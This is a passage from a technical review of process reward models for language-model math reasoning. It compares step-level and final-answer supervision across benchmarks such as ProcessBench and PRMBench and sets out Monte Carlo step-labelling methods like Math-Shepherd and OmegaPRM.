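Most PRMs aren't strict enough for this to affect them much. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM found the error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. Averaged over the four sources, the original Math-Shepherd PRM found 13.9% of the errors and the version trained on PRM800K found 38.2%. Only the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released found more than half, at 53.9% and 58.1%. (These averages give the seven GSM8K solutions as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Pooling all 521 gives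 the larger of the two PRMs about 66%.) Best-of-N doesn't penalize a PRM for passing these solutions, because their final answers are right, so its results overstate how well a tolerant PRM checks steps.

Their third piece of evidence is where the lowest step score falls. That score largely determines the product of the step scores and fully determines their minimum. For four publicly released PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If it fell at random in an eight-step solution, the figure would be 12.5%. The final step usually contains the answer, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that these PRMs have come to score answers more than reasoning, much like ORMs.

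That reading is plausible but not the only one. If a PRM estimates values, its score for a failing solution should keep falling as failure becomes more certain, and will often be lowest at the end even if it first dropped at a much earlier error. At least one of the four, the original Math-Shepherd PRM, was trained on value estimates. The position of the lowest score therefore doesn't show whether a PRM's scores don't depend on the steps or change gradually in response to them.

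The clearest evidence that best-of-8 can miss large differences between models may be Zhang and colleagues' comparison of a PRM and an ORM, each with 72 billion parameters. In best-of-8 with the smaller policy, the PRM averaged 69.3% and the ORM 68.9%. On ProcessBench, where they had the ORM score each successive prefix of the solution, the PRM got 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. The two tests can even rank models in opposite orders, which happened when Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on labels from different sources.

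Best-of-N is still a reasonable test for someone who only wants right answers, but it is a poor test of whether a PRM can check reasoning.

### PRMBench and approved mistakes

PRMBench (2025) scores a model's judgments of individual steps and sorts its test cases into three groups by type of fault. The simplicity group tests whether the model detects redundant steps and circular reasoning. The soundness group covers false or inconsistent steps. The sensitivity group includes missing conditions and wrong steps that look right.

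A redundant step can still be valid, so a PRM that learned to treat neutral steps as correct should accept it. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of the two released PRMs, scores 49.0 for redundancy and 71.0 for soundness. The low redundancy score may mean that the benchmark and the training labels define a good step differently, and the overall score of 65.5 includes both redundancy and soundness.

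Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that on PRMBench this same PRM judged 95.4% of the correct steps correctly but only 30.7% of the wrong ones. They blame the training data, in which correct steps greatly outnumber wrong ones, and the cross-entropy loss, which treats each step separately and so rewards a PRM for favouring the more common label.

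The threshold may also be partly responsible. When correct steps are common, a PRM that is unsure about a step should give it a score above 0.5. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also reject more good steps. Lightman and colleagues used a stricter threshold when they labelled data for smaller PRMs with their large one. The large PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels, so they counted a step as wrong if the negative label had a probability above 20%.

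Agrawal and colleagues instead changed the training, teaching the PRM to score a right next step higher than a wrong one after the same prefix. This reduced the share of mistakes that the PRM approved from 69.3% to 47.1%. PRM800K supplied only about 26,000 such pairs, so they created many more by using a later step of the same solution as the "wrong" next step. Such a step may be true but premature, which again makes the score less a measure of validity.

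They also show why approving mistakes does more damage in best-of-N than rejecting good work. Take a reward model that only accepts or rejects whole solutions. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's solutions that are right and $\alpha$ the share of wrong ones that the reward model accepts. If it accepts every right solution, then as N grows the chance of choosing a right one approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

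With $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, this limit is 0.68. For a reward model that rejects half of the right solutions but never accepts a wrong one, the limit is 1, because with enough samples it will accept a right one. Real PRMs give graded scores, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. Their results can fall as N grows, as happened with the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained.

### Results in 2026 and harder tests

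The table shows how some of these models do on both step-level tests. GPT-4o and o1-mini are general OpenAI models from 2024 that researchers prompted to find the errors.

| Model | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | 78.3 | not reported |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | 75.8 | 74.6 |
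| GPT-4o, prompted | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 | 68.8 |

GPRM-14B is a PRM with 14 billion parameters that writes an analysis before it gives a verdict. Its ProcessBench score is high for its size but lower than the 78.3 of the larger 2025 PRM. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues leave that larger model out of their ProcessBench comparison. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also found a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM strongest overall, although its own method did better on the MATH part. The top ProcessBench scores for trained PRMs seem to have risen little since early 2025. The prompted models in the table are two years old, so the table doesn't show how the strongest general models of 2026 would score.

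Papers sometimes report different scores for the same PRM. GenPRM-7B, another PRM that generates text before judging, scores 67.4 on PRMBench according to Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, but 50.5 according to Agrawal and colleagues. A difference of a few points between scores from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one PRM is better than another.

GPRM's main change is to judge each step using the steps that follow it, along with its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In one analysis, the version without later steps found the first error in 49.2% of cases and named the wrong step in 37.6%. Adding the later steps reduced the rate of naming the wrong step to 15.7%. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues explain this largely by detours, steps that look flawed until the solution returns to them and uses them. This may be a better way to judge solutions that explore and backtrack. But if a later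 step can change the verdict on an earlier one, the verdict no longer describes local validity, which depends only on what came before. Using later steps also requires more computation if the PRM guides the policy during writing, because the policy must complete each candidate before the PRM can judge its next step.

Besides *Hard2Verify*, newer tests extend step-checking to problems with images and to tasks outside mathematics. VisualProcessBench has 2,866 solutions to visual problems and 26,950 human step labels. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports a best score of 62.23 on it, only 2.44 points above a standard PRM. Agent Error Bench tests whether a model can find the earliest mistake in the record of a system that carries out tasks such as web shopping. GPRM-14B, trained only on mathematics, found it in 54.0% of cases, compared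 with 45.0% for a method built on GPT-4.1 to find such errors and 28.0% for simply prompting GPT-4.1.

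## Step labels compared with final-answer labels

Final-answer labels cost almost nothing when a program can check the answer, so step labels are worth paying for only if they lead to better models. Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison in 2022 and found that process-based training improved the reasoning but hardly changed the number of right answers. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that step labels also led to more right answers. Later work suggests the advantage depends on how accurate the step labels are and whether a right answer reached through a wrong step counts as a success.

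### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues ran their experiments on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter language model. In the most process-based version, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate the dataset's worked solutions. In the most outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples in its prompt and otherwise learned only from final answers. For up to five rounds, it wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those with the right answer. This method, which they call final-answer reinforcement learning (RL), needs one to four tokens of human-supplied text per problem, while SFT needs hundreds.

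The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that the model got wrong. Trace error covers only solutions with right answers, since checking the answer already catches the rest. Pairs of annotators estimated it from 200 such solutions per model.

| Training | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
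|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer RL | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| SFT | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| SFT | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| RL against an ORM, no SFT | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| SFT, then RL against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| SFT, then RL against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

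With majority voting, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same final-answer error. The 1.2-point difference is about 16 problems, which could easily be chance. Both gave much lower error than the untrained model with five examples in its prompt, which had an error of 41.5%. But the model trained only on final answers had a much higher trace error, 19.8% compared with 11.4%. This gap remained when an ORM chose the solutions.

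The wide ranges in the last column run from the share of solutions that both annotators rejected to the share that at least one rejected. SFT has the lower trace error by either rule, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, but its size is not. When an ORM chose the solutions, both annotators rejected about four out of 200 for final-answer RL and about one for SFT.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a different form of reinforcement learning without SFT. Instead of training the model on every solution with a right answer, they trained it on the one that the ORM scored highest. Average trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, which they describe as closing much of the gap. This result is less secure because the share of solutions that both annotators rejected didn't fall, going from 2.1% to 2.6%. The whole improvement comes from solutions that only one annotator rejected, though those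 rejections may well have been right.

Only the two rows with a PRM involve step labels. SFT is process-based because the model imitates complete human solutions, but nobody labelled steps for it. Using the PRM instead of the ORM to choose among the SFT model's solutions reduced final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1%, a difference of about nine problems, and trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%. In reinforcement learning after SFT, the ORM did slightly better on both measures. It also did better when the model wrote a single solution, without a reward model choosing among several (31.2% final-answer error, compared with 34.4% for the PRM).

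The PRM also depended on final-answer labels. People had labelled only 1,560 solutions, so the researchers started its training from the finished ORM. The paper therefore gives good evidence that worked solutions improve reasoning, but very little that step labels do better than an ORM.

Two smaller experiments tested whether process-based training helps in other ways. In one, the system declined to answer the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident. Final-answer error on the rest fell about fivefold for the SFT model and threefold for the model trained by final-answer RL. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can judge confidence better when the steps are more reliable, but they say this needs more investigation. In the other, they tested the models on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH without further training. Final-answer error was between 63% and 68%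 for every method they list, with no trend by type of supervision.

### Outcome reward models that imitate step labels

Choosing solutions with an ORM reduced the SFT model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. This is surprising, because trace error is measured only on solutions with correct answers, and the ORM was trained only on whether answers were correct. Among solutions that reached the same answer, it must have given higher scores to those with better reasoning.

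Uesato and colleagues checked this on 162 human-labelled solutions with 913 steps. The ORM's predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that a network can learn to recognise a correct step more easily than it can learn to work out the answer itself and compare it with the solution's.

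Part of the gap also has a simpler explanation. Suppose a six-step solution goes wrong at step 5. The final-answer label for step 1 is "incorrect", but nothing in step 1 shows that the solution will fail. If most solutions that begin this way succeed, the best prediction is "correct", which matches the step label but not the final-answer label. An ORM that only estimated the chance of success would therefore tend to agree with the step labels early in a solution.

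This can't explain the results for the last step, which the researchers also reported separately. At that step, the two labels differ only when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, and the ORM still agreed more often with the step labels. This is better evidence that the ORM had learned something about valid reasoning, but it depends on the solutions with right answers and wrong steps, and the 162 probably included few of those.

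Uesato and colleagues warn that the finding may be specific to their domain. It may depend on how much harder it is for the network to work out the answer without the written steps. It may also depend on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers, as in grade-school arithmetic. Wrong steps lead to right answers much more often in the olympiad problems in ProcessBench. On that test, the large ORM of Zhang and colleagues did far worse than their PRM of the same size. An ORM may learn to check steps as a by-product of training on easy problems, but this result suggests that we can't rely on that for hard ones.

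### More right answers on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model on MATH, using a stronger model and far more step labels. Both reward models started from a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict the next token. The researchers kept the policy fixed, so the experiment tested only how well each reward model chose among the 1,860 solutions the policy wrote for each of 500 test problems.

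The solution that the PRM scored highest had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM chose a right answer for 29 more problems than the ORM, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. Combining the PRM's scores with voting made no noticeable difference.

Lightman and colleagues also divided the problems into five groups by how often the policy solved them, and the PRM outperformed the ORM in every group. On the easiest problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of solutions increased, which had also happened with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier.

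They didn't report trace error. Their result is therefore about right answers, the measure on which Uesato and colleagues had found little difference.

Some MATH problems had probably appeared in GPT-4's training text, so the researchers also tested both reward models on recent exams. They used Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college-level courses, and two American Mathematics Competitions, AMC 10 and AMC 12. Each method chose from 100 solutions per problem.

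| Exam | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

(The paper's text gives the total as 224, but the counts for the individual exams add up to 234.)

The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and was ahead overall only because of the AMC problems, which are the most similar to MATH. The PRM led the ORM by only three or four problems on the AMC problems, but its lead was larger on the AP exams, two of which aren't in mathematics. This suggests that what a reward model learns from step labels carries over to unfamiliar subjects better than what it learns from final-answer labels, though the evidence is weak because each AP exam has only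 45 to 60 problems.

### Giving both reward models the same solutions

The large PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions as well as different labels. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, which consists mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large with no overlap. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have put it at a disadvantage, because so few of those solutions reach the correct answer. An ORM trained on a mixture of PRM800K and random solutions performed no better than the original ORM.

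Some final-answer labels were also wrong as judgements of the whole solution, because a solution with wrong steps was still labelled correct if it reached the right answer. It is debatable whether this is a weakness of outcome supervision or only of checking answers with a program.

To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues again used the large PRM in place of human labellers, as in their active-learning simulation. They trained small reward models, whose base models had about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. For each training set they sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and then labelled the same solutions in three ways:

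- The large PRM labelled each step up to the first one it judged wrong.
- The large PRM labelled the whole solution, as correct if it judged every step correct and otherwise as incorrect.
- A program labelled the whole solution by its final answer.

The researchers tested each small reward model by having it choose one of 500 solutions to each problem. Those trained on step labels did best at every training set size. With the largest training sets, models trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, and those trained on final-answer labels came third.

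The gap between the two small ORMs shows how much performance suffers when training labels accept wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer. The same labeller determined whether solutions contained errors for both the small PRM and the better ORM, so the gap between them shows the benefit of also labelling where the error is. Lightman and colleagues consider this second gap the more relevant comparison because they think MATH may exaggerate the problem of right answers from wrong reasoning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from process supervision at about 8%, and estimates that it is equivalent to an eightfold increase in training compute.

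This is a fair test of which labels are more informative for a given number of solutions, but it doesn't account for what the labels cost. Step labels cost little in the simulation, but those in PRM800K came from paid human labelers, while a program can check millions of answers to MATH problems for almost nothing. Someone with a fixed budget has to choose between a small number of solutions with step labels and a very large number with final-answer labels.

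### Does the amount of step supervision explain the difference?

Lightman and colleagues don't think their results conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues. In Lightman and colleagues' small-scale experiment, a reward model trained on a few solutions with step labels did about as well as one trained on many solutions with outcome labels. They think the same thing happened in Uesato and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, and that step labels work better once there are enough of them.

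Uesato and colleagues had 1,560 solutions with step labels. They trained their outcome reward model (ORM) on 96 solutions for each of 7,118 problems, or about 680,000, more than 400 times as many. Reaching similar accuracy with so few step-labelled solutions would be impressive.

But their PRM started from the trained ORM, so it had also learned from all those final-answer labels. Its results show what a few step labels add to a large amount of outcome supervision, not what they could do alone. The small-scale experiment doesn't test a few step labels alone either, because its smallest training sets had one solution per problem, which would be about 12,000 solutions if the researchers used the same training problems as for PRM800K.

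Differences between the datasets may also explain the results. GSM8K is easier than MATH, and its final-answer labels are closer to step labels because fewer right answers come from wrong steps. Difficulty alone probably isn't a sufficient explanation, since the PRM was ahead even on the MATH problems that the policy found easiest. The difference in how often wrong reasoning reaches the right answer could still have an effect.

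Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test as part of a larger comparison in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained PRMs and ORMs from the same base models on PRM800K, which has many step labels, and used them to choose from 16 solutions to each GSM8K and MATH problem. The PRMs did better than the ORMs, as Lightman and colleagues would have predicted.

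Lightman and colleagues had thought PRM800K unsuitable for training an ORM. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the smaller ORM did worse than majority voting, possibly because its training set had too few correct solutions. The amount of step supervision therefore remains a plausible explanation, but nobody in these papers has tested it properly. A proper test would vary the number of human step labels while keeping the problems and the ORM the same. GSM8K is no longer a good benchmark for this test, because majority voting with a small model already solves nearly all of its problems.

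### Is it harder to learn from final answers in theory?

The usual argument for step labels is that a model trained on outcomes has to work out which step caused a failure. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much more data this requires. Its main result is that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Many researchers had expected an exponential difference.

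In this setting, a policy takes $H$ steps and each step has a true reward. Under process supervision, the dataset records each step and its reward, whereas under outcome supervision it records the steps and only their total reward. The proposed method fits a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose totals match the recorded totals as closely as possible. A standard algorithm can then use $\hat r$ in place of the missing step rewards.

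Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the total that the learned rewards predict for it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded solutions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The coverage coefficient $C$ compares $\pi$ with the old policy, which generated the recorded solutions. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of a situation and an action, of how often $\pi$ reaches the pair to how often the old policy did. The theorem holds if the true reward function is one of those under consideration, the old policy generated the solutions independently, and total rewards lie between 0 and 1.

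To keep the error bound the same, the number of solutions $n$ has to grow in proportion to $H^3$, so doubling the number of steps $H$ requires eight times as many solutions. This is an upper limit, so the real requirement may be lower. Process supervision also needs more data as $C$ grows, so outcome supervision increases the data requirement only by the factor that depends on $H$.

The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A learned reward might be too high for an early step and too low for a later one, and the total would still be right. Jia and colleagues show that these errors become detectable if many solutions pass through the same situation. The data then combine different beginnings with different endings, and errors that cancel in one combination make the total wrong in another.

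That argument doesn't transfer easily to language models. A model's situation is usually all the text so far, so two solutions that begin differently never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss models that choose one token at a time. $C$ then becomes a ratio for whole solutions, which can be enormous. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 steps, the ratio is $2^{20}$, more than a million. The guarantee for process supervision gets worse in the same way, so outcome supervision is still not much harder in the formal sense. But with a ratio that large, neither guarantee is much help in predicting how a real training run will go.

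The theorem's setting differs from mathematical reasoning in a second way. The theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, so that both kinds of data describe the same goal. That assumption fails if the step labels mark whether each step is valid and the outcome is whether the final answer is right. The two false lines about 12 × 15 − 30, for instance, would still get the full outcome reward. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

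Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem limits only the error in total reward, so individual step rewards can still be wrong. For example, $\hat r$ could be 0.2 too high for every first step and 0.2 too low for every second step without affecting any total. Such errors don't matter when choosing a policy, but they can mislead someone trying to find which step is wrong.

Jia and colleagues also consider a learner that can sample continuations from any point. They prove that the advantage of a step under any fixed policy, meaning how much the step changes that policy's expected reward, can serve as a step reward. The expected sum of these advantages over a solution sampled from the policy being trained equals that policy's expected reward minus the fixed policy's. Maximising the expected sum therefore maximises the trained policy's expected reward. Using the fixed policy's expected reward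 after each step as the step reward, without subtracting what it was before the step, can lead to a worse policy.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, argues that a learner with only outcome labels needs more examples than one with step labels, by a factor of about $n/\ln n$, because it has to search $n$ steps for the error. Here $n$ is the length of the solution, so the factor is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, which ignores polynomial differences. The thesis recommends process supervision when one can verify that the steps aren't redundant, and otherwise treats outcome supervision as equally efficient.

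A sevenfold advantage in data efficiency wouldn't justify human step labels where a program can check answers, because collecting seven times as many final-answer labels is easy. The advantage could matter a great deal for problems with no answer key.

### Comparisons outside mathematics

Most of the evidence for PRMs comes from mathematics. Lee and colleagues ran their main experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects with ten options each. They compared four kinds of reward model. The ordinary ORM and PRM output scores directly. The two generative models, like GPRM, first write an analysis, one of the whole solution and the other of each step.

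Across the 14 subjects, the ordinary ORM and PRM chose about equally well among solutions from five policies. The generative ORM did best overall, and the generative PRM did worst. The pattern was the same with two other base models, and tuning the training settings made little difference to the PRMs. But on mathematics, the ordinary PRM had done better than the ordinary ORM, and the generative ORM was only slightly ahead of the generative PRM.

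This controlled comparison found no advantage for step labels, but the MMLU-Pro steps were labelled by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whereas people had labelled the mathematical steps in PRM800K. The MMLU-Pro outcome labels came from the answer key. To test how much labelling errors could matter, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the step labels in PRM800K, and the ordinary PRM got much worse. The comparison therefore shows that step labels from a model of that quality gave no advantage, but it can't show whether accurate step labels would help outside mathematics.

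The generative PRM was also at a disadvantage because it had fewer training examples than the generative ORM. The researchers used another model to write example analyses for both, and discarded those that disagreed with the existing labels. An analysis for the PRM had to agree on every step up to the first error, while one for the ORM needed only the right overall verdict. This left 94,156 examples for the PRM and 171,780 for the ORM. The filtering removed most of the long solutions from the PRM's set, so it had few of them to train on.

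Lee and colleagues also argue that PRMs are inherently worse at judging long solutions. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, each step adds some error to the logarithm of that product. They prove that the expected squared error of a PRM then grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, if the errors aren't too strongly correlated. They also prove a limit on the error of ORMs that doesn't depend on length, but the proof assumes something about the variance of that error. Experiments are needed to show whether ORMs judge long solutions as well as short ones.

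Their data support the argument only in part. As solutions got longer, both PRMs became worse than the ORMs at predicting whether the answer was right. Across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and improvement over majority voting was −0.608 for the generative PRM but −0.058, practically zero, for the ordinary PRM. For the two ORMs it was positive, at 0.316 and 0.399.

Their other explanation is that PRMs fail to recognise when a solution recovers from a mistake. They tested this on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which make up 15.3% of the total. The PRMs did particularly badly, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones. The ORMs did better. Their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions, so they weren't just recognising the answer. This agrees with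 Uesato and colleagues' earlier findings about ORMs and reasoning steps.

But the 15.3% of ProcessBench is 521 solutions, the same 521 that Zhang and colleagues used to test whether PRMs notice errors. Zhang and colleagues counted it as a success when a PRM found the wrong step, while Lee and colleagues counted it as a failure when a PRM rejected the solution, because the answer was right. Some of these solutions include a later correction of the mistake, and a PRM that rejects them is too strict. Others leave the mistake uncorrected, or have a gap in a proof, and still reach the right answer. A larger PRM that detects more of those errors would score lower in Lee and colleagues' test, even though it is better at checking steps.

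## Step labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive because someone has to read every step. In 2023, researchers found a way to label steps without human readers. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, a program checks the final answers, and the step's label depends on how many are right. This is called a Monte Carlo label, after the technique of estimating a probability by random sampling. These labels made PRMs affordable without hired labellers, but they estimate a model's chance of reaching the right answer from a step, which can be low even when the step is valid, or high when it is false.

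### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They estimate this potential in three stages:

1. Cut the solution off after the step.
2. Give the problem and the steps before the cut to a language model, the completer, and sample N continuations that each end in an answer.
3. Compare each answer with the reference answer.

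Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be the answers and $a^*$ the reference answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. The soft label is the share that succeed:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \max_j \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

Suppose the completer continues the step "12 × 15 = 180" eight times, and seven continuations reach 150 while one makes a subtraction error. The hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.875. If the step is instead "12 × 15 = 190", suppose seven continuations end on 160, and one rechecks the product and ends on 150. The soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is still 1.

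The soft label estimates the value $q_t$ for the completer. With only eight continuations, the estimate is rough. If the true value is 0.5, the label will typically be off by about 0.18.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training sets, then sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The completer, a language model for mathematics called LLemma-7B, wrote eight continuations from every step. If the average solution has six steps, that comes to about 21 million continuations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computing, but say it costs far less than human labelling.

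The procedure labels every step, whereas OpenAI's labellers stopped at the first error. It can label the steps after an error because it doesn't judge whether each step is correct.

### Choosing among 256 solutions

Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly because these fit a standard language-model training setup. They used it to choose among 256 solutions per problem, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 MATH problems. In the last column, the chosen answer is the one whose solutions have the highest total PRM score.

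| Policy | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | PRM-weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

The PRM beat the ORM with all three policies, though its lead with DeepSeek-67B was only eight or nine problems. On GSM8K, it led by 0.7 to 1.4 points, and weighted voting did worse than the PRM alone.

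In this comparison, both reward models learned from the same solutions and reference answers, and no person added information about the steps. So whatever the PRM gained must have come from the completer, whose attempts show roughly where a solution could no longer be salvaged. The comparison doesn't hold computation equal, though. Labelling a six-step solution takes 48 continuations, which could instead have been 48 more solutions for training the ORM.

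Wang and colleagues also report that on MATH their PRM outperformed one trained on PRM800K. They suggest this is because their dataset was four times as large and its solutions resembled those of the policies they tested, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4. Neither explanation concerns the accuracy of the labels, which best-of-N results can't determine.

Wang and colleagues checked the labels directly by labelling 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations per step from LLaMA2-70B, the hard labels matched the manual ones 86% of the time. An older method, which uses a language model to judge whether a step follows from some step of the reference solution, matched them at most 75.6% of the time. The 86% figure doesn't apply to the released data, for which a much smaller completer wrote eight continuations per step. Accuracy fell as they sampled more than four, which they attributed to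 false positives, wrong steps labelled "correct". They didn't repeat the check on MATH, the harder of the two datasets.

They also found that a completer made considerably worse labels when it had not been trained on the tested questions, and concluded that it should see the questions in advance. That is possible for a fixed training set, but the result suggests that labels for unfamiliar problems would be less accurate.

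### Finding the first error with fewer continuations

Finding the first error in a solution doesn't require sampling continuations after every step. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, introduced OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the error with fewer samples. They take a solution with a wrong final answer and sample continuations from its midpoint. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, they conclude that the first half is sound and search the second half. If none does, they search the first half. They keep halving the section they search until a single step remains.

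In the paper's illustration, the solution has eight steps. A quarter of the continuations from step 4 succeed, so the first error comes after step 4. Half of those from step 6 succeed, so it comes after step 6. None from step 7 succeed, so step 7 is the first error. The search tested three positions instead of eight.

Luo and colleagues ignored line breaks and divided each solution into about 16 pieces of similar length. A binary search then tests four positions instead of 16, so with eight continuations at each position, it needs 32 continuations per solution instead of 128. A piece can end in the middle of a sentence, but they argue that this does no harm, since many of the steps in Math-Shepherd's data don't make sense as units either.

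The search explicitly assumes that there are no false positives or negatives, meaning that a prefix has a successful continuation among those sampled if and only if it contains no error. This assumption fails when a solution recovers from a mistake. If a continuation from step 7 had corrected the mistake, the search would have moved on and marked step 8 as the first error.

A misleading test result does more damage in a binary search than when every step is tested, because it sends all later tests to the wrong part of the solution instead of spoiling a single label. If each of four tests has a 5% chance of being misleading, the search ends on the right piece only 81% of the time.

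OmegaPRM also reduces computation by reusing continuations. Suppose six of eight continuations from a prefix succeed. The two that fail give new faulty solutions, each with its first error presumably after the shared prefix. The algorithm stores these solutions and can search them in turn, so one problem produces a tree of partial solutions that branch from shared prefixes. This is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to choose moves in Go.

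The algorithm has to decide which stored continuation to search next. It favours those with a high value of

$$Q = \alpha^{1-m}\,\beta^{\ell/L},$$

where $m$ is the share of successful continuations from the prefix, $\ell$ is the length of the continuation in tokens, and the constants are $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$. A wrong continuation of 500 tokens gets 0.76 if six of the eight from its prefix succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. A second term favours prefixes that the search has visited less. The preference for mistakes where success was likely is modelled on the "convincing wrong-answer" solutions that Lightman and colleagues sent to their labellers.

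With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labelled examples using OmegaPRM and 200,000 by testing every step. Binary search reduces the computation per solution only about fourfold, so most of this 75-fold difference must come from the tree. But examples from one tree share much of their text, so the gain in information is probably less than 75-fold. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the OmegaPRM examples.

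The abstract reports that the method raised the accuracy of a Gemini Pro model on MATH from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain comes from majority voting over 64 solutions, which reached 67.2% without a PRM. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added 2.2 points, or 11 of 500 problems. Weighting them by a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%, and using one trained on Math-Shepherd's data gave 67.2%. With a second policy, Gemma 2 27B, OmegaPRM raised accuracy from 54.7% to 58.2%, compared with 57.4% for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

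*MM-PRM* (2025) applied the same search to school problems that include images, and produced about 747,000 step labels from only 10,000 problems with checkable answers. The method still needs a reference answer for every problem, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation of their own work.

### How eight continuations mislabel a step

If a continuation succeeds with probability $q$, the hard label from $N$ independent continuations is 1 with probability

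$$1 - (1-q)^N.$$

If the completer succeeds 5% of the time from a valid step in a hard problem, all eight continuations fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%, and the valid step gets the label "wrong". If the completer corrects a wrong step 20% of the time, at least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%, and the wrong step gets the label "correct".

Sampling more continuations reduces one error and increases the other:

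| Continuations | Valid step (succeeds 5% of the time) labelled wrong | Wrong step (repaired 20% of the time) labelled correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 59% |
| 8 | 66% | 83% |
| 16 | 44% | 97% |
| 32 | 19% | over 99% |

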